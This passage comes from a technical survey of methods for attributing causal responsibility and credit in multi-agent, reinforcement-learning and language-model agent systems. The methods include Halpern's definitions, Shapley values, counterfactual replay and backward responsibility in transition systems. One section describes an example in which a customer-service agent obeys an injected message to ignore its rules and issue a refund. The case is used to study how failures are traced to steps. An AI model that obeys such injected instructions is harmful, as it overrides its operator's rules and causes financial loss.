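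The second condition requires the cause and its contingency together to contain nothing superfluous. In the paper's example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because if the poison is kept in the wine, an antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have poisoned the other drink, so the bodyguard could not affect the result. Changing the assassin's action alone would save the victim, so the bodyguard's action is superfluous and only the assassin's counts as a cause.

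An older remedy for such examples is to exclude abnormal contingencies. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this excludes too much here. A world in which the assassin poisons the drink with the antidote is abnormal, so excluding it leaves the death with no cause.

The paper's own definition combines the two conditions. It starts from a minimal set of actions that would undo the outcome if changed. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the replay as in the original episode, and part of the contingency otherwise.

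The definition still gives an odd result in the earlier example of the poisoned coffee, where the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added an antidote. For the victim to die, we must remove the antidote and also make the assassin poison the coffee anyway. The bodyguard has the same information in the actual and the changed world, but the assassin does not, so the antidote still counts as a cause of the survival. This case has the same structure as the robot's two checks, so no rule that looks only at this structure can separate them. Separating them requires a further rule about which contingencies are normal, which Triantafyllou and colleagues say their definition can accommodate.

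### From causes to degrees of responsibility

An agent may contribute several actions to a cause. For one cause and its contingency, Triantafyllou and colleagues write Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility as

m/n,

where m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause and n is the total number of actions in the cause and contingency. If the cause is a single action with k other changes, this is the familiar 1/(1 + k). The agent's degree is its highest ratio over all causes.

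Triantafyllou and colleagues see two problems with this rule. It does not account for how many causes an agent takes part in, even though an agent with more ways to change the outcome had more power over it. It also lets an agent lower its degree of responsibility by being ready to make further mistakes. An assassin who poisons the victim's water at the first opportunity and would not have tried again has a degree of 1 for the death. If he would have tried again, saving the victim takes two changes, and his degree falls to 1/2.

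They therefore exclude an agent's own actions in the contingency from n, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. They also replace the highest ratio with a weighted average over the causes. The four versions they test differ in what counts as a separate entry in that average.

The test case is the card game Goofspiel, played by two teams of two. Each player starts with the cards 1 to N. In every round, the players see a prize card and each play one card from their hand, and the team with the higher total wins the value of the prize. The two players on one team are the agents whose responsibility the program measures, and their opponents are part of the environment. Each player knows only the current prize, their own remaining cards and whether their team is ahead.

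In one game with N = 5, all four players matched the prize in every round, and the game ended 0–0. The paper lists 19 combinations of causes, alternative cards and contingencies that would have led to a win for the agents. The first agent could have won the game by playing a 1 or a 2 in the first round. This loses the round, but the opponents play lower cards once they are ahead. The second agent could also have started with a low card, but one later action would have had to change as well. Applying the paper's formulas to its list gives the following degrees of responsibility for the draw.

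| Method | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ratio (Chockler and Halpern) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average over distinct causes | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average over causes and alternative cards | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Average over causes, alternative cards and contingencies | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| The same, weighted by the points gained | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The first agent has twice the responsibility of the second under one method and less than half under another, although the causes are the same. The second agent needed a second change to turn the draw into a win, which lowers its highest ratio, but it had more ways to do so.

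*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses Shapley values instead, but scores a set of strategies rather than a recorded episode.

### How often the definitions disagree

Triantafyllou and colleagues then examined 50 games that the agents had failed to win for each N from 4 to 8. They counted how often the but-for definition and Halpern's modified definition broke the two conditions. With N = 6, the two agents take 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, Halpern's definition included two or more actions in causes even though the agent's information had changed, and the but-for definition included three or more. Under Halpern's definition, most games had at least 13 causes, and in most games four or more causes contained something superfluous.

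Correcting these violations changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50 to 112 per cent in the most affected game, depending on the method, though the typical change may be much smaller. Since a degree runs from 0 to 1, 112 per cent presumably means a combined change of 1.12 out of a possible 2. Chockler and Halpern's rule was the most sensitive to the condition on information, but removing superfluous causes changed its result in only one of the 250 games.

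The experiment uses the two conditions as the standard, so it measures how often the definitions disagree. Whether the corrected degrees are better depends on whether one accepts those conditions. The program also had complete information about the policies and chance events, which an investigator of a real failure would not have.

### Searching through the possible changes

If each of 12 actions has three alternatives, an exhaustive search for causes has to replay about 16.8 million combinations of actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues limited each cause and its contingency to four actions in total, which would leave about 47,000 combinations in this example.

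Triantafyllou and Radanovic replace the exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in programs that play board games. The method builds a tree of possible changes, tries some of them and does more of its searching in the branches that look promising. It can skip many branches, such as those that cannot raise any agent's degree of responsibility. Once changing a set of actions undoes the outcome, it can also skip any larger set containing those actions, because the larger set cannot be minimal.

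They tested the tree search on the card games Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades. They compared each method's assignment of responsibility with the one that someone with full knowledge and unlimited computing time would reach. Given the same amount of computation, the tree search almost always came closer to that assignment than random search, brute-force search or simplified versions of itself.

If the record contains too little information about the chance events, many different sets of events could have produced the same game, and the average over them can be far from the true degrees even with unlimited computation. In the corridor example, the average of 0.64 is wrong every day because the true degree is always either 0 or 1.

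### Separating skill from luck

An agent can win because it chose well or because a coin fell the right way. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use replays to divide an episode's return among its actions. The players in their Shapley calculation are the actions. For a set Z of actions, the program replaces each action in Z with one drawn from a baseline policy, which represents what the agent might have done instead. The value of the set is

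f(Z) = actual return − average return in the replays.

The actions' credits add up to the actual return minus the average return when the baseline chooses every action. An action that made things worse gets negative credit.

The replay reuses the recorded events as long as it stays in the recorded states and takes the recorded actions. When the state or action differs, it draws a new result. If it returns to a recorded state, it can reuse the record again.

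The paper's opening example has two branches, and the agent chooses between them with its first action. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent and the baseline both pick all their actions at random, and there is no discounting. The replay rules then give the following credits.

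| Episode | First action | Last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, reward 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Luck branch, reward 1 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Luck branch, reward 0 | −3/16 | −3/16 |

Li and colleagues report that their method gives the last action no credit on the luck branch, and gives the first action more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch. Under these rules, both statements are true on average but not in individual episodes. After a win on the luck branch, the last action gets a credit of 3/16 because changing it makes the program flip the coin again, and the new result is worse half the time. Over many episodes, losses on that branch cancel out this credit.

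This happens because of the model of chance. Li and colleagues assume that each combination of state and action has its own random draw, as in the second row of the table of chance models, whereas Gumbel-Max models share the luck between actions. If the coin instead falls the same way whatever the last action is, that action gets 0 credit in every episode. The first action then gets 1/4 after a lucky win and −1/4 after a lucky loss. It still gets more credit in the lucky win than in the skilful one, because choosing the luck branch was a good move when the coin came up heads.

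Li and colleagues point out that their assumption doesn't restrict the decision process itself, because every such process has a causal model with independent draws. Such a model is enough for finding a good policy, which depends only on probabilities, but an explanation of one episode depends on which causal model is true.

In another of the paper's examples, the return is 100U + X, where U is a coin flip worth 0 or 1 and X is an action worth 0 or 1. Li and colleagues give the action an effect of exactly 1, with no variance, which requires the coin flip to be the same in the original episode and the replay. But their replay draws a new reward whenever the action changes, so the flip stays the same only if its result is part of the recorded state.

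### Credit for training and credit as an explanation

These credits are mainly meant to help agents learn. During training, the program replaces the reward for each action with the action's estimated credit, so an early action that led to a much later reward gets credit immediately. The average new reward for an action in a state is the action's average credit over all the episodes in which the agent took it in that state. Li and colleagues prove that replacing the rewards this way leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

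On a 100-step version of the two-branch task without added noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. When strong random noise was added to every reward, the new method succeeded most often. In a second task, the agent had to pass up a small immediate reward at every step to reach a larger one at the end. When this task had 15 steps or more, only the new method worked, and only in combination with a technique that repeats the most informative episodes. Every run began with one successful episode in memory. The new method needed fewer episodes than the other methods on this task but not less simulation overall, because each episode required 16 extra replays.

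During training, the baseline is the agent's own current policy. This suits learning because the credit shows whether an action did better than what the agent usually does. But it is a poor choice for explaining a fully trained agent. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the baseline replaces each action with itself, so the replay doesn't change and every action gets a credit of 0.

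An explanation therefore needs a different baseline, and the choice of baseline can change how much credit each step gets. Li and colleagues show this with an agent that has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the baseline is an agent that acts at random, all the steps get similar credit because success requires every one of them, and the credit tapers off only after the door is open. When the baseline is an agent that takes the shortest path to the goal and ignores walls, picking up the key and opening the door still get credit, but the steps after the door get almost none because the baseline agent would have taken them too.

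The second explanation is more informative for someone who takes walking for granted. The degree of responsibility needs no baseline policy because it depends only on whether some alternative would have changed the outcome, not on how likely the agent was to choose it. Computing the credits also requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state, so they can't be computed for most episodes recorded in the physical world.

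### Re-rolled steps in language-model agents

Agents built on language models are easier to replay in one respect, because a program can restore the text the model had read before any given step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call causes the loss, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

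To find the responsible step, Shah's program goes back to a step, has the same model choose again and lets the agent continue from there. It repeats this many times and compares how often the run fails. It can also force a particular action, change the result of a tool call, edit the history or switch to another model. Asking another language model to read the record and name the responsible step is unreliable. The best result for this approach on the Who&When benchmark, which Shah cites, was about 14 per cent.

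Replaying an episode from one step also means making new random choices at every later step. If the decisive error comes at step five, replaying from step two gives the agent a new chance to avoid it, so the decision at step two appears to affect the outcome even if it was irrelevant. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the last step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference to the failure rate.

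This rule identifies only one step, so it cannot describe a failure that requires two errors. For such failures, the program estimates Shapley values. The players are the steps, and a coalition is a set of steps that keep their recorded actions while the model chooses the actions at all other steps again.

Shah tested both methods on small artificial models with known answers. In a three-step model whose middle step was decisive, the commitment rule found that step. In another model, the run failed only if the first two steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and their sum was 0.909, compared with the correct sum of 0.91. The correct sum implies that each of the first two steps goes wrong 30 per cent of the time and has an exact Shapley value of 0.455.

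In the same model, single-step effects do not add up because going back to the first step also resamples the second. Going back to the first step lowers the failure probability from 1 to 0.09, while going back to the second lowers it only to 0.3. The two effects, 0.91 and 0.70, sum to 1.61, far more than the total effect of 0.91. The commitment rule would select only the second step. Each error has a degree of responsibility of 1, since the run would have succeeded without it.

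These tests show that the estimators work on simple three-step models, but not how well the program finds the causes of real failures, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools, because replaying a real refund would pay out the money again.

### Total and direct effects of a step

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, removes the re-rolling by keeping the chance events of later steps the same. He compares three measures on an artificial agent with four steps. The agent retrieves a value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and later makes a tool call that copies this value 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. The other two steps, one before the retrieval and one before the tool call, have no effect. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's value. In the recorded run,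 both values are 1, so the outcome is 1.

Each entry in the table is the average change in the outcome when the agent chooses again at that step. For the direct effect, all later actions stay as they were.

| Step | Total effect, new chance events | Total effect, same chance events | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
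| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the replay draws new chance events, the first idle step looks exactly as important as the retrieval, because replaying from that step also resamples the retrieval. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal in every possible run of this agent, so no threshold or larger sample can separate them. When the replay keeps the original chance events, both idle steps have an effect of exactly 0.

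A step can affect the outcome and still get a result of 0. In one run out of ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value, so a retrieval of 1 leads to a tool call of 0 and an outcome of 1/2. Under the same chance events, a retrieval of 0 would have led to a tool call of 1 and the same outcome. The retrieval's direct effect is 0.25 in size, but its effect through the tool call cancels it, so the total effect is 0. Under Halpern's modified definition, the retrieval is an actual cause even though it fails the but-for test, because the outcome depends on it when the tool call is held at its actual value. The effects cancel exactly only because both values have equal weight in the outcome. Mahale chose equal weights as the worst case for his own measure.

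A step can also get 0 because the model always chooses the same action there. If the tool call always copies the retrieved value, choosing again changes nothing, so all three effects are 0 however important the call is. Li and colleagues' credits have the same weakness when a trained agent is its own baseline. Mahale recommends reporting, with each effect, how often the action changed. If the action never changes, an investigator has to force a different one to learn anything about that step.

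Mahale also ran Shah's commitment rule on this agent. The rule selected the tool call in all 60 runs, but the retrieval had the largest total effect under the same chance events in 52 of them. Both results are correct, because the tool call is the last point at which the outcome could still change, while the retrieval usually made the most difference to it. An engineer can use the commitment rule to find where to block a bad outcome at the last moment, and the total effect to find the source of the error and correct it.

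Keeping chance events the same in a replay is difficult with a real language model. The model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on a random draw and on everything before it. Once the history differs, the same random number can select a different token. Mahale measures the difference between two sets of token probabilities by their total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set into the other. At a distance of 0.18, the best possible method selects the same token 82 per cent of the time. Reusing the random number selected the same token only 41 per cent of the time in one test with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and less than 1 per cent of the time in some tests with larger vocabularies. The best possible method needs both sets of probabilities at every step, which takes an extra run of the model.

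Even a model that always picks the most probable token may not give the same answer twice. Mahale cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 answers to the same prompt at this setting included 80 different versions. The answers varied because the load on the servers affects how they group and process requests. A replay therefore needs the random draws and the exact software and hardware, as well as an ordinary log of the agent's actions.

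Mahale has published a plan to test whether the records companies keep would identify the same steps as a causal analysis. He has not run the test because he had no live system to run it on.

### What one failed record leaves open

Developers who train agents on thousands of episodes may not be able to afford replays of each one. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, assign responsibility from the record alone. In their example, a user asks a shopping agent for item A and wants to pay by gift card. The agent does the following:

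1. It selects item B by mistake.
2. It checks whether B is in stock.
3. It continues with B although the shop's reply now shows that this is the wrong item.
4. It switches to item A.
5. It pays by credit card.

A separate language model judges each action using only what the agent could see at the time. The second action gets no penalty of its own because nothing yet showed that the item was wrong. The third action is penalized because the agent missed a visible chance to correct the error. This standard is closer to Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame than to their degree of responsibility, since it depends on what the agent could have known.

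The first and third actions share the penalty for the wrong item equally, so the training program doesn't count the same damage twice. The fourth earns credit for the repair, but only up to a fraction of the penalty for the original mistake, because otherwise an agent could increase its total reward by making errors and then fixing them. The credit-card payment is a separate error with its own penalty.

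Diao and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters in this way. At each size, their method scored highest on five of six benchmarks for tool-using agents. These results show that the scheme is useful for training, but the benchmarks do not measure whether the individual shares are right.

Diao and colleagues describe equal shares as a neutral convention, because a single record cannot show how much each decision contributed. Suppose an agent makes two errors and fails its task. If either error alone was enough, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the failure took both errors, each has a degree of 1. If the first error was enough and the second made no difference, the degrees are 1 and 0. The record looks the same in all three cases. Equal shares match the Shapley values in the first two and are wrong in the third.

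Two replays, one correcting only the first error and the other only the second, would show which case applies, provided the chance events stay the same. If the failure required both errors, the task succeeds in both replays. If either error was enough, it fails in both. If only the first error was enough, the task succeeds only when that error is corrected.

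## Responsibility of states in a model of every possible run

Replaying an episode shows what happens when a few of its decisions change. A complete model of the system lists every state and every possible move between states, so a program can use it to check all the alternatives, including ones that no recorded episode contains. Engineers already build such models for model checking, in which a program either proves that no possible run breaks a requirement or returns a run that does, called a counterexample. A counterexample can be very long, and in many of its states another choice might have made no difference.

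### Backward responsibility

In 2024, Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices*, introduced a score for how much power each state had to prevent a failure. They call it "backward" because it looks back at one particular run. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take a run that breaks the requirement, for instance by reaching a state that the system should never enter.
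2. Choose a coalition, meaning a set of states in which the system may move differently than it did.
3. In every other state on the run, delete all moves except the one that the run took.
4. Check whether suitable moves in the coalition's states guarantee that the requirement holds. If they do, the coalition has a value of 1, otherwise 0.
5. Repeat this for every coalition and calculate each state's Shapley value.

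Step 3 keeps the rest of the run as it was, much as Halpern's modified definition holds variables at their actual values. But a changed move can lead to a state that the run never visited, so the run doesn't show what would have happened there. For every such state outside the coalition, the pessimistic version of the score assumes the worst possible move and the optimistic version assumes the best.

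The paper's example is a small railway. At switch s₁, a train can go to s₂ or s₃, and each of these leads either to the destination or to an unfinished line, where the train has an accident. The train went from s₁ to s₂ and then onto the unfinished line. A different choice at s₂ alone would have prevented the accident. A different choice at s₁ alone would have sent the train to s₃. The optimistic version assumes that s₃ would have led to the destination, so changing s₁ would have been enough. In the pessimistic version, changing s₁ would have prevented the accident only if s₃ were changed too.

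The Shapley values follow from the six orders in which the switches can join a coalition. In the pessimistic version, s₂ makes the difference in the four orders where it joins before at least one of the other switches, so its score is 2/3. The switch s₁ makes the difference only in the order s₃, s₁, s₂, and s₃ does so only in the order s₁, s₃, s₂. In the optimistic version, whichever of s₁ and s₂ joins first makes the difference.

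| Switch | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| s₂ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| s₃ | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |

The last column gives the forward responsibility, which does not depend on a particular run and assumes the worst choice in every state outside the coalition. Any two switches can then prevent an accident but no single one can, so they share responsibility equally, like the three parties in the parliament example.

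The scores add up to 1 if at least one possible run meets the requirement. A state scores 0 if it has only one outgoing transition or if every run from it fails the requirement.

The pessimistic score of 1/6 for s₃ looks strange, because the train never went there. Baier and colleagues defend it by arguing that s₁ could have avoided the accident only with the help of s₃. The score makes sense as a measure of the power to prevent the accident, but less sense as a share in causing it, since s₃ played no part in what happened.

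### The two checks

Applying this method to the delivery robot requires a model that records whether the robot has already checked its parcel. The corridor and the second checkpoint therefore each appear twice, once with the parcel checked and once with it unchecked.

Under policy B, the robot skips the first check, goes down the corridor, skips the second check and loses the parcel. A different action at either checkpoint would have saved the parcel, whatever happened in the other states. Each checkpoint state therefore scores 1/2 in both the optimistic and the pessimistic version. The corridor, which has only one way out, scores 0.

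Each skipped check has a degree of responsibility of 1 but a Shapley value of only 1/2 here, because Shapley values divide a fixed total among the checkpoints. If the robot had passed 50 checkpoints and skipped every check, each checkpoint would score only 1/50, although a check at any one of them would have saved the parcel. A state can therefore have a low score even if a different decision there would have prevented the failure, when many other states offered the same chance.

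### Why one version is easy to compute and the other is hard

For requirements of the form "never enter a bad state", the optimistic score is really a yes-or-no answer. Baier and colleagues prove that a state has a positive score exactly when it could have prevented the failure alone, and that all such states score the same. If there are w of them, each scores

1/w.

A program can test the states one at a time, and the running time grows only with the square of the size of the model. However, the scores don't rank the states that could have prevented the failure.

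The yes-or-no answer can still be useful. In peg solitaire, a player removes pegs by jumping over them and wins if only one is left. Baier and colleagues analysed a lost game of twelve moves. The last position with a positive score came just before the eighth move. The player could still have won from there with six correct jumps, but a win was impossible after the eighth move.

The pessimistic score can rank states. In a model of Dresden's main railway station, a train arrived at the wrong platform. One switch alone could have sent it to the right platform, and it scored 3/4. Three other switches could have done so only if all three had been set differently, and they scored 1/12 each. Four switches on another route to the right platform scored 0, because that route also led through the first switch, which could correct the error without them.

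Chockler and Halpern's formula would give the first switch a degree of responsibility of 1 and each of the other three 1/3, because two more switches would have to change. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, object that this formula depends only on the smallest set of changes, so a state that matters in a single small coalition gets a higher degree than one that matters in hundreds of slightly larger ones. Shapley values depend on all the coalitions. The psychological experiments with team games suggest that people also notice how many ways there are to make somebody decisive.

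Counting all the coalitions takes a lot of computation. Even deciding whether a state's pessimistic score is above 0 is NP-complete. Calculating the score is at least as hard as the problems in #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists.

The 2025 paper extends the method to other kinds of requirement. For example, a robot may have to reach a goal eventually, or keep returning to a charging station for as long as it runs. The most general kind the paper covers is a parity requirement, which assigns each state a number and is met when the highest number visited infinitely often is even. The table shows how hard the calculations are, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

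| Requirement | Optimistic: is the score above 0? | Optimistic: exact score | Pessimistic: is the score above 0? | Pessimistic: exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | Fast | Fast | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Reach a goal eventually | Fast | Fast | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Keep returning to a goal | Fast | In #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Parity | In NP | In #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |

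The optimistic scores are no longer all equal when the robot has to keep returning to a goal. To avoid a bad state or reach a goal once, the robot only has to leave the recorded run at one state and never rejoin it. A robot that has to keep returning to its charging station may travel in a loop that rejoins the recorded run several times, and it may need a move other than the recorded one each time. A state can then be responsible even though changing the move there alone would achieve nothing.

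### Larger models and groups of states

Exact calculation is impossible for large models, so Baier and colleagues also estimate the scores from random coalitions of every size. For a model of the Dresden switches with 54 states, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.0009 after one second of sampling on a laptop. For a model with 1,280 states, it was 0.01 after a minute. All the scores add up to 1, so the average score in the larger model is below 0.001, and estimates this imprecise can only pick out states with unusually large shares. If the estimates add up to much less than 1, the program has probably missed important coalitions.

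Grouping states reduces the work further because the program then treats each group as a single player. One model of a file-transfer protocol had 5,192 states, and a minute of sampling was not enough to cover it. Grouping its states by the part of the file being sent left 64 groups, and one second of sampling then gave a standard deviation of 0.0006.

*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2025) groups states to make the scores more meaningful. A group can contain all the states that one part of a program controls, or all those in which a variable has a particular value. Actions can also be scored, with some changes to the model. For the robot, "the parcel has not been checked" would probably be a more helpful explanation than a list of individual states.

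But grouping can change the scores considerably. Suppose five parallel switches replace s₃ in the railway example, and s₁ can send the train to any of them. The pessimistic score of s₂ falls from 0.67 to 0.52 and that of s₁ rises from 0.17 to 0.36, because s₁ now needs only one of the five switches. Treating the five switches as one group restores the original scores. In the original example, grouping s₁ with s₃ gives them a joint score of 1/2, although their separate scores add up to only 1/3. Grouping s₁ with s₂ instead gives s₃ a score of 0, because that group never needs s₃.

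The robot's safe delivery under policy A shows that grouping can also determine which state gets the credit. Since the method works for goals as well, a program can compute which states could have made the parcel go missing. In the pessimistic version, the first checkpoint scores 1/2. The second checkpoint, reached after the first check, scores 0 because nothing the robot did there could have lost the parcel. The other 1/2 goes to the second checkpoint without an earlier check, a state the robot never visited. If the two versions of the second checkpoint form a group, the group scores 1/2, and both checkpoints' scores then equal their degrees of responsibility.

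*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* also presents an algorithm that finds suitable groups automatically. It starts with a few large groups, works out which have a positive score and splits some of those. It stops when every group with a positive score contains a single state. This identifies the responsible states but not their exact scores. Baier and colleagues report that this can be several orders of magnitude faster for large models with few responsible states. They used the algorithm, together with manual grouping, to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

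### Counting the successful runs that pass through a state

Another score that uses a complete model measures how often successful runs visit a state. Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*, define the importance of state s for reaching a target t under a given policy as

importance(s) = P(the agent visits s and later reaches t) / P(the agent reaches t).

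An importance of 1 means that every successful run passes through the state, and 0 means that none does. The start and the target always have an importance of 1. The same formula works for a path, with "follows the path" in place of "visits s".

If no policy is given, the score consists of the lowest and highest importance that any policy can produce. Only policies with some chance of reaching the target are considered, because the formula would divide by 0 for the others.

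Kobialka and colleagues illustrate this with a loan application. An applicant can apply directly or ask for a consultation first. A direct application has no errors 95 per cent of the time. The bank considers half of these straight away and asks for a consultation about the other half. An application with an error always needs a consultation. In the consultation, the applicant either applies again or becomes angry and quits. The remaining applications all go to the same review, where the bank may ask for one round of changes before it decides.

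Both bounds are 1 for the review, because nobody can get a loan without it, and both are 0 for the angry state. The path "apply directly and make no error" has a lower bound of 0.9 and an upper bound of 1. The upper bound is reached when applicants give up after an error, so that all the loans go to people who made none. The lower bound is reached when people who made an error carry on, while those who made none quit if the bank asks for a consultation. Out of 100 direct applications, 47.5 without an error and 5 with an error then reach the review, and 47.5/52.5 is about 0.90. Quitting during the later round of changes as well hardly affects this figure. During the consultation, the policy that gives the lower bound needs a record of whether the application contained an error. One such yes-or-no record is always enough to reach the bounds.

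In the example, a bank employee wants to know how important the consultation is. Under the model's probabilities, its importance could be anything between 0 and 1. It is 1 if every applicant asks for a consultation first, since all the loans then pass through it, and 0 if everyone applies directly and quits when the bank asks for a consultation, since none do. Kobialka and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are most informative when the bounds are close together.

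They also offer a narrower version that considers only policies with the highest possible chance of reaching the target. No such policy gives up on the loan, so the bounds for the consultation narrow to 0.525 and 1. Even someone who applies directly needs a consultation in 52.5 per cent of cases, 47.5 per cent without an error and 5 per cent with one. The bounds for the error-free path are now both 0.95. This version is usually better for advising an applicant, because it leaves out policies that reduce the applicant's chance of getting the loan.

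### Five case studies

Counting only the best policies also makes the computation much faster. Model checkers normally find the best policy by improving it one state at a time. That works for a single probability but not for a ratio, because changing one action can affect both the numerator and the denominator. Kobialka and colleagues therefore write the general problem as a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that multiplies unknown quantities together and is hard to solve. If only the best policies count, the chance of reaching the target is a known constant and there is always a solution that picks one definite action in each state, so a linear program with yes-or-no variables is enough.

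The method was tested on five case studies. GrepS is a service that tests programming skills, BPIC12 and BPIC17 are records of loan applications, MSSD contains listening sessions from Spotify, and Epidemic is an artificial model of vaccination. The table gives the average time to calculate one bound on a workstation, with a time limit of one hour.

| Case study | States | All policies | Best policies, quadratic | Best policies, linear |
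|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrepS | 64 | 0.06 s | 0.17 s | 0.03 s |
| BPIC12 | 129 | 1,617 s (66 of 258 timed out) | 2.95 s | 0.02 s |
| BPIC17 | 158 | 23 s (1 of 316 timed out) | 2.66 s | 0.07 s |
| Epidemic, 7 people | 962 | not tested | 2.28 s | 0.01 s |
| Epidemic, 8 people | 1,379 | not tested | 648 s (6 of 34 timed out) | 0.01 s |
| Epidemic, 19 people | over 1,379 | not tested | 1,754 s (38 of 78 timed out) | 0.05 s |

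The smallest Spotify models had about 36 times as many states as the loan models. For the Spotify models, the researchers used only the linear program, calculated only lower bounds and sampled ten states per model. Most calculations finished within an hour, but up to 23 timed out for the models built from half or more of the sessions. The number of possible successors is another difficulty, as a single state in the largest model had over 5,600. The linear and quadratic programs gave nearly the same scores, differing by at most 0.03.

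For BPIC12, the method listed creating an application and accepting an offer among the indispensable steps, and very long calls about incomplete information among the harmful ones. A program learned the model from the bank's records, so these results need some caution. If no recorded customer got a loan without a certain step, the model may contain no way to skip it, even if the bank would allow that. Long calls may also result from a weak application, and then shortening them would not help anyone get a loan.

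### What each score tells a user

The two-check example shows how far apart the two scores can be.

| State | Responsibility for the loss (policy B) | Share of successful runs (policy A) |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 1/2 | 1 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 |
| Second checkpoint | 1/2 | 1 |

The corridor has an importance of 1 because the robot passes through it on every delivery, although the robot has no choice of action there. Under policy B, no parcel ever arrives, so importance for the delivery is undefined.

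Importance describes where an agent passes on its way to success, which a warehouse manager needs to know before closing a corridor for repairs. If the lower bound on a state's importance is 1, no policy can reach the target without passing through that state. If the upper bound is 0, no successful run passes through it. Kobialka and colleagues show both cases in a grid world where an agent needs a key to get past a river of lava. Three squares are indispensable, six are deadly and most are optional.

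Values in between are harder to interpret, because the formula leaves out failed runs. If 90 per cent of the successful runs pass through a state, 90 per cent of the failed ones may too. In the loan example, every applicant who carries on reaches the review, including those the bank later rejects.

Backward responsibility identifies where a different choice could have prevented a particular failure. It suits a developer who has a failed run and wants to know which decisions to look at first. But it ignores probabilities. If a detour would have led to an accident once in a million trips, the pessimistic version treats it like a detour that always leads to one, unless the state where the accident is decided belongs to the coalition. Baier and colleagues let a modeller assign some states to the environment so that those states get no responsibility, but the calculation still assumes the worst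 in them once the run has changed.

### Applying the scores to a neural policy

Both methods need a finite model of the agent's surroundings, but a neural network that plays a video game or drives a car does not come with a list of states and moves. Someone has to write the model by hand or learn it from recorded episodes. Speeds and distances have to be divided into a limited number of ranges, and the railway example shows that such divisions can change the scores. Kobialka and colleagues leave deep reinforcement learning to future work and expect it to require new ways to translate a network's internal representations into states the method can use.

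Given a model, backward responsibility does not require access to the network, because the policy affects the calculation only through the recorded run. Two agents that fail in the same way therefore get the same scores, even if they would have acted differently in every other state. This limits what the scores can explain about a particular agent. A network can produce an action for any state, so a program could use its actual choices in the states off the run instead of assuming the best or the worst. In the railway example, the program would compute the network's action at s₃. If that action sends the train to the destination, a different action at s₁ would have been enough to prevent the accident, as in the optimistic version. Otherwise, preventing it would have required different actions at both s₁ and s₃.

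A recorded run can also visit the same state several times, as when a robot drives in circles before it fails. The original method excludes such runs, and the extension to other requirements allows a run to repeat states only if it ends in a loop that continues forever. Adding the time step to the state solves this, but it multiplies the number of states by the length of the episode.

The importance of a state under one fixed policy is easier to estimate. A developer can run the agent in a simulator and measure the fraction of its successful runs that pass through the state. With 1,000 successful runs, the estimate is usually within 0.03 of the true value. The developer needs a rule for deciding when the agent has visited the state, but no model of the moves. The bounds over all policies are harder to estimate this way, because an agent's own runs reveal little about routes it never takes.

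## Value gaps and rankings of important decisions

Many agents learn Q-values, so a developer can often rank an agent's decisions by importance without a model of every possible run. The further apart the Q-values in a state are, the more reward the agent can lose by choosing the wrong action there.

### The gap between the best and the worst action

The simplest score for a state is the value gap between its best action and its worst:

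I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses this gap to choose which moments of an agent's behaviour to show people. For example, when a car is driving through a city, it doesn't matter much whether it takes this turn or the next if it arrives at about the same time. On a highway, missing the exit can cause a long delay, so the state just before the exit has a large gap.

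The gap does not depend on which action the agent took, so it shows that a choice mattered but not whether the agent chose well. Shi and colleagues' counterfactual Shapley values divide a similar gap among the state features, whereas the gap here scores the decision as a whole.

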